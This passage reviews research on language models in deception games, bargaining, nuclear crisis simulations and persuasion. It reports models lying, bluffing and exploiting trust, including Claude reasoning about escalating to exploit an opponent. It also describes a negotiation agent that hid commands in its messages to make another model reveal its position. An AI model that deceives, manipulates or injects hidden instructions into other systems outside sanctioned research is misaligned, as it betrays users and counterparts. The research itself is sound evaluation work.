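| | Werewolves played by X | Werewolves played by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers played by X | 20% | 40% |
| Villagers played by Y | 35% | 55% |

Against the same villagers, X's werewolves win 20 percentage points more often than Y's. Against the same werewolves, Y's villagers win 15 points more often than X's. X is therefore better at deceiving, and Y is better at detecting deception. If the two models played only each other, with both roles weighted equally, X would win 52.5% of the time, which would hide most of this difference.

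Zelai Xu and colleagues used this design for a tournament of five agents, with 100 games for every pairing of villagers and werewolves. When all seven players were copies of their agent, the villagers won only 30% of games, so a werewolf win rate of 60% would be a poor result in that setting.

If a ranking ignores roles, a player can rise just by getting the easier role more often. If villagers win 30% of the time and werewolves 70%, a player who is a werewolf in two games out of seven should win about 41% overall. An equally good player who is a werewolf in 60% of games should win 54%.

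Even separate win rates don't measure how well villagers detect lies. A villager can vote correctly and lose because the others didn't listen, or win because the seer was lucky. *WOLF*, a Werewolf test for language models, therefore records deception for individual statements, using labels from both the speaker and the other players. This gives separate measures of how often players lie and how often others notice.

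The Mafia data that Clay and colleagues used showed that a player's role can't replace these labels. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of language models playing Werewolf in Chinese, gives the same warning. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester to the usual roles, three models playing the doctor differed widely in how many of their own statements they marked as deceptive. After the first day, GPT-4.1 marked none, Llama marked 20 to 33%, and DeepSeek's share varied between 0% and 100% from round to round. A doctor may have good reason to lie, since revealing the role invites the werewolves to attack.

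### LieCraft: choosing whether to deceive

Werewolf assigns the liar's role, so it can't show whether a model would choose to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a game that gives models this choice. Before each of three missions, five players secretly choose to cooperate or defect. They then play cards that help or harm the mission, discuss what happened and may accuse someone. A defector earns a bonus if the mission suffers enough harm and the cooperators don't catch a defector.

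Players see which cards came up but not who played them. Even five cooperators playing well would produce three harmful cards about 9% of the time because of bad draws, so a defector can plausibly blame luck.

The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. They used the same rules in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. The table shows how often six of the models chose to cooperate, along with their TrueSkill ratings:

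| Model | Chose to cooperate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 78% | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 76% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 21.8 |

Accusations were scored separately, with an adjustment for how hard the defectors were to find. With $d$ defectors among the $n = 4$ other players, a correct accusation scores $n/d$, a false one scores $-(1 + d/n)$, and accusing nobody scores $1 - 2d/n$. If there is one defector, the scores are 4, −1.25 and 0.5. Accusing a player at random would then average about 0.06, so a player can't get a high score just by being willing to accuse.

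Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accusation score. Claude was the most successful defector, but it rarely chose that role. At the minimum of 30 games per setting, it would have defected about 50 times, and over 90% of its defections came from two settings, the fantasy quest and a criminal gang. The estimate of its skill at defecting is therefore uncertain and may not apply to the other eight settings. Across the 12 models, better accusers also tended to be better defectors. Olson and colleagues consider this worrying because one would want models that can detect deception without being good at deceiving.

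The cooperation rates aren't a simple measure of ethics, because in the criminal setting cooperating means carrying out the crime. Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically, but the rules offered defection as a legitimate choice and rewarded it.

Another experiment suggests that greater willingness to defect doesn't always come with greater skill. It tested versions of the open models that had been altered to seldom refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals. Because of cost, the study left out the strongest models of its time, such as Claude 4 Opus and o3, which are now well behind the leading ones.

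### Rankings of general models

Several rankings build on Werewolf Arena, a test that Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) created at Google. Models in the test bid for the right to speak, so choosing when to speak is part of the strategy.

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models, with separate ratings for playing as werewolf and villager. Each pair of models played ten matches, for 210 in total, and GPT-5 came first, as The Decoder reported. Each model played 60 matches, or about 30 in each role if the sides were balanced. A win rate from 30 matches has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the results can identify large differences but not the order of similar models.

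Kaggle's Game Arena, a public testing platform launched with Google DeepMind, added Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in an evaluation from 22 January. Models play both sides and are ranked by an "equilibrium rating". *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes ratings of this general kind that stay the same when somebody adds copies of a model, a change that can distort Elo ratings. The January standings do not include the stronger models released since.

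In the card game Coup, players can choose whether to lie and can calculate some of the odds. Each player holds hidden character cards and can claim to have any character, but loses a card if another player successfully challenges the claim. In one game, GPT-5 worked out that only three Dukes, an Assassin and a Contessa were left. GPT-5 held the Assassin, so its opponent's last card had a 75% chance of being a Duke, and GPT-5 did not challenge.

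Imran ran 53 games of Coup among six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with public discussion and some without. All six bluffed at times, and bluffs succeeded 7.4% more often without discussion. Claude Opus 4 never bluffed successfully when players could talk. Discussion may hurt bluffs because a player who explains a false claim gives the others more to doubt, but with so few games, the difference could also be luck.

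## Testing language models in bargaining and crisis games

In a bargaining game, everybody knows who is buying and who is selling, unlike in Werewolf, where players hide which side they are on. The buyer and seller instead hide the worst price they would accept. Researchers usually set these limits themselves, so they can score a deal exactly. In crisis games, players make threats instead of offers, and researchers mainly study whether players do what they announce.

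### What a deal is worth

Suppose a seller won't take less than 40 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than 60. These limits are their reservation values. The difference of 20 is the surplus, the total gain available from trading. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5, so the seller gets 75% of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses this share to measure how well an agent bargains. It also checks that the agent never accepts a deal that leaves it worse off, such as buying this bicycle for 65.

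An agreement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. When only the price is at stake, every deal between 40 and 60 is efficient, because changing the price just moves money from one side to the other, and the surplus is lost only if the two sides fail to agree.

A 75% share isn't always a sign of skill. In a standard model of bargaining by Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If the seller makes the first offer, its share of the surplus should be

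$$\frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b},$$

where $\delta_s$ and $\delta_b$ are the fractions of a deal's value that the seller and buyer keep after waiting one round. If the seller keeps 90% and the buyer 80%, the seller should get about 71% of the surplus, which means a price of 54.3. If the buyer is the more patient one, the seller should get only 36%, for a price of 47.1. A deal at 55 would be ordinary for the first seller and excellent for the second. The model assumes that both sides know each other's limits, which is rarely true in these experiments, but patience and the order of offers probably matter anyway. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies both in an experiment with nine language models and 2,160 negotiations.

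### Deal or No Deal

Five years before CICERO, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to bargain in ordinary English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two players divide a set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but the players value individual items differently and can't see each other's values. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

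In one game, a person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each of three balls at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. These are three of the possible deals:

| Agent gets | Person gets | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and balls | Book | 4 | 3 |
| Book | Hat and balls | 6 | 7 |
| Book and hat | Balls | 10 | 6 |

The person asked for the first deal, which is inefficient because it gives the balls to a player who has no use for them. The agent held out for the last one and got it. Lewis and colleagues present this as an example of stubbornness, but the deal also gave the person twice as many points as their own proposal would have.

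The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily. To make it bargain harder, they tried reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against another copy of the network. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze one copy and regularly retrained the other on human conversations. They also tried planning, in which the agent drafted ten replies before each message, simulated five ways the conversation might end after each reply, and sent the one with the best average result.

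Against the imitation agent, planning raised the average score from 5.4 to 7.3, and combining it with reinforcement learning raised it to 8.3. The results against people, who were told that their partners were human, were quite different:

| Agent | Deals reached | Agent's points per deal | Agent's average, all games | Person's average, all games | Deals that were efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
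| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 69.1% |
| Planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 78.3% |
| Both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 82.4% |

The agent with both methods got the best deals and outscored its human partners, but it reached so few deals that it averaged slightly less than the imitation agent, and its partners averaged much less than the imitation agent's partners. The agent with planning alone had the best average. Lewis and colleagues note that the tougher agents often just reworded the same demand. This worked on the imitation agent, but many people preferred getting nothing to giving in, and neither the training partner nor the simulations had prepared the agents for that.

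The paper also says the agents learned to deceive. In its example, an agent asked for four books that were worthless to it, then gave them up as if making a concession. The agent never said it valued the books, so this is closer to an inflated opening bid than to a lie, although it could mislead a partner just as well.

### Warm and dominant agents

By 2025, a person could create a negotiating agent by writing instructions for a general language model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition for such agents with 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. Every agent used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, or a job offer. The lease and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on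 the ones that mattered less to them.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. They then compared the ratings with the results. In the negotiations over several issues, the pattern was:

| Outcome | Warmer instructions | More dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
| Agent's points, counting failed negotiations | More | No significant difference |
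| Agent's points when it reached a deal | Fewer | More |
| Total gain for both sides when they reached a deal | No significant difference | Less |
| Partner's satisfaction | Higher | No significant difference |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached deals more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and averages 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal 70% of the time and averages 60. The warm agent then averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42.

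The lower score per deal doesn't prove that warm agents gave too much away. If they reached agreements with stubborn partners that colder agents gave up on, those extra deals would probably have poor terms and lower the average. The entrants also wrote their own instructions, and those who told their agents to be warm may have written instructions that were better in other ways.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the other model reveal its position, a trick that has little to do with ordinary bargaining. It then questioned any offer worse than that position. Other agents rated it among the worst 4% of partners, which lowered its place in the competition because the ranking also counted partners' satisfaction. The best agent overall prepared at length before negotiating and had instructions to keep its preparation secret. It reached a deal 81% of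 the time and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for its partners' satisfaction.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

The competition compared instructions and kept the model the same. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did roughly the reverse. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then bargained for them on the company's messaging system. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began.

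Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, everybody's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't learn until the end that the models differed or which market was real. The real one used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

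In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In the most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

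People rated the fairness of deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The small differences aren't very surprising, because a seller who gets $38 can't see that the buyer would have paid $65.

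Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices, and Anthropic found no significant difference after adjusting for that. Dominant agents did claim more per deal in the competition, but it had hundreds of times as many negotiations, enough to detect smaller effects.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that Opus bargained better than Haiku in this market. However, the comparison involved only one company's models and staff, and the trades in the mixed markets never took place. It also doesn't show how either model would do against a person, since agents did all the bargaining.

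### Bargaining against people for real money

Researchers have tested people playing for real money and people playing against language models, but rarely both in the same study. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, people had a direct reason to bargain well, but they never played against the language models. They received a bonus equal to their gain in one randomly chosen game, and earned $12.24 on average, including a fixed $4.

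Vaccaro and colleagues had people negotiate with the agents from their competition. Anyone who completed at least five negotiations could win a prize based on their average result. In total, 259 people took part in 1,550 negotiations, or about six per agent. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent. The clearest result so far is that people and language models tended to judge negotiating partners similarly, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that people also like a warm style, but not that it leads to better deals with them.

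*PieArena* (2026), which tested language agents in realistic negotiations, used more experienced people, students who had taken a full MBA course in negotiation. They could win $200 in a lottery for completing a deal, whether or not it was a good one. Taking part also counted towards their grade, and they had to write an assignment about how well they did. Larger stakes might not have changed much, since a review of 74 experiments cited in the paper found that average bargaining behaviour did not differ substantially between high, low and no stakes.

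### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself.

On every turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts what its opponent will do. It then chooses a public signal, which states its intention, and a private action, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time. The options run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the software gives each one a number from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models see only the options' verbal descriptions, not these numbers.

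Payne compares the signal $s$ with the action $a$ on this scale. They match if $a = s$. The model exceeds its signal if $a > s$ and bluffs if $a < s$. Four turns from the games show how this works:

| Turn | Signal | Action chosen | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against GPT-5.2, turn 40 | 175 | 850 | Exceeds its signal |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini, turn 17 | 175 | 175 | Match |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini, turn 18 | 350 | 80 | Bluff |
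| GPT-5.2 against Gemini, turn 19 | 725 | 725, which an accident raised to 1,000 | Match before the accident |

The accident in the last row is part of the simulation. Actions at the nuclear level have a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than what the model chose, and the opponent can't tell that this has happened.

Models choose the signal and the action in the same step, so a mismatch between the two can't come from a later change of plan, as CICERO's broken promises could. Overall, signals matched actions about 70% of the time. The rate was 72 to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini.

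Claude's consistency fell sharply as the crisis escalated:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Bluffed | Exceeded its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. But the table sorts turns by action, which could produce much of this pattern without any strategy. Suppose a model picks a mild signal 80% of the time and, independently, a mild action 80% of the time. Its mild actions would then match their signals 80% of the time, while its severe actions would exceed their signals 80% of the time. Sorting the turns by signal would better test how far an opponent could trust Claude's signals.

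Claude's private reasoning is stronger evidence that it meant to mislead. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Claude expects its opponent to predict restraint and writes that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

A false signal also can't mislead an opponent about the current turn if, as the paper's description of a turn says, neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted. (Another passage calls signals a way to communicate within a turn, which doesn't fit that description.) By the time an opponent reads that Claude planned only to posture, it can also see what Claude did. Signals can still build a reputation or carry threats about later turns.

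### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no stated deadline, and 12 had one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. For each model, a difference in win rate this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

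GPT-5.2's signals were usually restrained and honest in open-ended games, and opponents learned that they could safely attack it. Payne argues that it exploited this reputation once it had a deadline. His main example is the game against Gemini in the table of four turns, where GPT-5.2 bluffed on turn 18 and launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19. Gemini had expected a conventional attack. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the action it chose, and the attack went beyond that signal only because of the accident. Gemini was surprised because GPT-5.2 suddenly changed its behaviour after many restrained turns. The change may have been planned, or it may just have been a reaction to imminent defeat.

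### Objections to the crisis games

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that the results can't be extrapolated to the real world because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but a player that conceded while its opponent attacked would normally lose ground. No model ever chose one of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Payne finds this alarming, but it may partly show that the models understood how to win.

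The instructions may also have encouraged some of the behaviour, because they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne calls Gemini a "madman" because it often described its unpredictability as a strategy, but one of his illustrative quotations comes from a game in which Claude played both sides. He responds to the concern about the instructions by pointing out that every model played both leaders and the three still behaved very differently. This is a good reason to think that the models differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be if the leaders were described more neutrally.

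News coverage simplified the results. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for threats. The paper reports that both sides signalled nuclear action in 95% of games and that at least some tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's action more extreme and once because Gemini chose it.

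Semafor also suggests that the companies' strongest models might have behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash weren't their makers' best models, and all three companies have released stronger ones since. The effect of using stronger models is hard to predict, since Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games and also came close to all-out war more often than the other two. No people played the game, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models were more aggressive or deceptive than people would have been under the same rules.

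## Judging what game results say about social ability

When a program wins a negotiation game, it is tempting to conclude that it would also be good at dealing with people elsewhere. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The agent wins a negotiation game.
2. Winning requires understanding other players and influencing them.
3. The agent therefore has these abilities.
4. It will therefore show them outside games.

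CICERO meets the first condition fairly well, because it was very likely better than its average opponent in the league. There is less evidence for general language models, which have mostly played Diplomacy against other models. Each of the later steps can also fail.

### How far tactics alone can go

In the CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues call persuasion and reasoning about other people's beliefs "powerful skills" in Diplomacy, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can win without them. The scores of two other agents, SearchBot and Diplodocus, don't show that CICERO could have done without its messages. Both scored about as well against people in no-press games, where nobody can talk, as CICERO did in games with negotiation. But a silent player in an ordinary game faces six people who can agree to attack it.

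A planner that sends no messages may still understand other players in a narrow sense, because it predicts their orders. So it helps to test understanding and influence separately.

In the closest existing experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues varied the messages between copies of CICERO and found little effect. But each copy could negotiate with at most two others, and no people took part.

A better experiment would put one copy of CICERO against six people and vary two things. The copy would send either its usual messages or bland ones, such as "Sounds good, let's keep talking", and its planner would either read the other players' messages or ignore them. Bland messages are a better comparison than silence, because people may turn on a player who never replies. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

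| | Usual messages | Bland messages |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads incoming messages | 26% | 22% |
| Planner ignores them | 21% | 19% |

Here, the planner scores 19% with almost no help from conversation, 4.7 points above an equal share. Conversation adds another seven points. With a standard deviation of 25 points per game, reliably detecting the four-point difference in the top row would take about 600 games of each kind.

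### Whose ability the score measures

An agent can also give good advice because that advice appeared in its training data. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, CICERO, playing Austria, suggests that Italy try a "lepanto" against Turkey. The lepanto is a well-known opening that probably appeared in the messages used to train CICERO's language model.

Another of their examples is better evidence of persuasion. CICERO, playing France, wants to keep Tunis, but Turkey insists on having it. CICERO points out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey calls them impossible targets, CICERO lists the moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey gives in. CICERO is answering this player's objection in this position, so it can't simply have repeated standard advice. However, both examples come from test games with the paper's authors, who chose which examples to publish. Researchers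 could reduce the role of familiarity by changing the map or rules so that published strategy no longer applies.

The harness can also supply part of the ability. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports that language models playing poker predicted their opponents' behaviour when they had a memory of earlier play, but showed no sign of modelling their opponents without it. People also need memory to model opponents, so needing it doesn't make the ability fake. But the result applies to the model together with its memory, and the same model may do much worse without it.

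*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. The best agents repeatedly relied on structure that their developers had built around the model. In the competition's version of Mafia, a few models made so many errors that an agent could rise in the ranking by avoiding mistakes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,855 strategic games. Its main findings about measurement concern whether the models gave valid responses and how the researchers framed the prompts.

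Success against models may not carry over to people either, as Gemini 3's results in So Long Sucker suggest.

### Whether theory-of-mind tests predict play

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. If models that scored higher on theory-of-mind tests also played better, we would have more reason to think that winners understand the other players. But most of these tests measure how well a model predicts somebody's behaviour, and a model can predict well without acting on its prediction.

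Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this with rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always chose the same option. The researchers measured how often the model could predict the opponent's choice and how much it lost by not giving the best reply:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's score in round $t$, and $r_t^*$ is the score from the best reply. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a defeat −1, so a player that chooses at random has an average loss of 1.

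| Player | Correct predictions | Average loss in play | Average loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors almost every time, yet it played at about chance level. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do much better in such a simple game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes a gap between predicting and adapting, though it relies on the same example.

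Other evidence suggests that theory-of-mind scores do predict how well models play. In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play the cooperative card game Hanabi, each in a group of five copies of the same model. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason, and the recipient wrote down a guess at that reason. Another language model then judged how well the two matched. Models whose guesses matched better also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76.

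With only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and stronger models may be better at both tasks. Some models also interpreted hints about equally well but had very different game results. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B both scored 82 out of 100 for interpreting hints, but Llama scored 7 for the game and Qwen scored 23. Hanabi players all want the same outcome, so the correlation may not hold in games where players have reasons to mislead each other.

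Agents can reach agreement even when they understand each other poorly. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between language models over five issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same thing. The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of the deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue.

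The researchers then gave finished transcripts to a model acting as an outside analyst and changed only the preferences assigned to the analyst. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when they were reversed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the analyst did use information from the conversation, but its answers were also biased toward its own preferences. The study needs repeating because it covers only two families of models and its authors aren't well known in the field.

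### From games to other settings

A Diplomacy player starts with fixed rules, a list of legal moves and a clear goal, whereas people outside games often have to work out what they want, and can propose new options or refuse to deal with someone. CICERO's league games were also short and anonymous, so it never had to keep anyone's trust for months.

Diplomacy permits lying. A model's lies in the game show that it can deceive, but they are much weaker evidence that it would deceive where people expect honesty. We don't assume that people who bluff well at poker cheat their customers. The same caution applies to the threats and false signals in Payne's crisis games, whose rules rewarded escalation.

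One reply is that the ability alone is a concern, since somebody can ask the model to use it. Another is that behaviour learned in games could carry over to other settings. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, for example, learned to invent evidence because it could earn them a reward. A general model trained on many games with such rewards might also invent evidence outside them.

The evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, the agent that improved most against an imitation program did slightly worse than the original against people, so its gains didn't carry over to human opponents in the same game. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) found that training small models to reason about the other speaker's mental state made them better at reaching their goals and maintaining relationships in simulated conversations, according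 to four model judges. However, the models weren't trained on games such as Diplomacy or Werewolf, and no people took part in the conversations.

A more direct test would train one copy of a model on a game that rewards deception and another on a similar game that doesn't. Researchers could then give both copies ordinary tasks, such as selling a bicycle with a hidden fault. Telling them to hide the fault would test their ability to deceive, and giving no instructions about it would test their inclination.

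### Persuading people directly

The strongest evidence about AI's influence on people comes from experiments that involve no game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The software assigned partners at random without identifying them as human or AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

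The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
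| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the non-political chat, while 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by about 7 pence.

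Unlike game scores, these experiments can show which changes the conversations caused, because assignment was random and no planner was choosing good moves in the background. They also compare AI with skilled people doing the same task.

But the AI's advantage seems to have come less from understanding each person than from giving them more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI was still level with experts, but the result suggests that a persuader can have a lot of influence without a detailed model of the other person. Long messages might fail in Diplomacy, where a player with five minutes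 and six conversations may not read them.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, no effect was detectable on a new decision to donate.

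The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers by text. Salespeople, professional negotiators or friends might do better than the people in these experiments. The persuaders also had nothing to trade and no promises to keep, so the results don't show that AI would be better at reaching agreements or earning trust over time.

### Fraud, coordination, teaching and mediation

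Bakhtin and colleagues warn that someone could use methods like CICERO's to manipulate people. CICERO's intents contain only moves in a board game, but a similar program could steer a conversation towards another goal. The team gives fraud as a harmful example and teaching a skill as a good one. They call for more research before anyone uses the technology in the real world.

The donation experiment is some evidence for the concern about fraud, because it shows that an AI can get strangers to give away money. But the charity was real and the amounts were small, and people are probably more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus. More worryingly, people in the political experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. Requiring an AI to identify itself may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which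 labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

CICERO's results offer some support for using AI to coordinate plans, but players who knew they were facing it often found it hard to plan with. Li and colleagues' negotiations are a warning to anyone who wants agents to make deals for them, because an agent that reaches an agreement nearly every time can still miss something both sides want.

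The evidence on teaching is also mixed. CICERO's advice seemed to help Diplomacy novices while they were receiving it, but that doesn't show they learned to play better without it. Hackenburg and colleagues' coaching experiment comes closer to testing whether people learn from an AI. In it, 43 debaters had eight hours to practise with the AI, review their own conversations and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

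A mediator needs to notice where two sides already agree. The analyst in *Mind or Message?* identified the shared issue only about 35% of the time, no better than the negotiators. A real mediator could do better by asking both sides about their priorities in private, which the analyst could not do.
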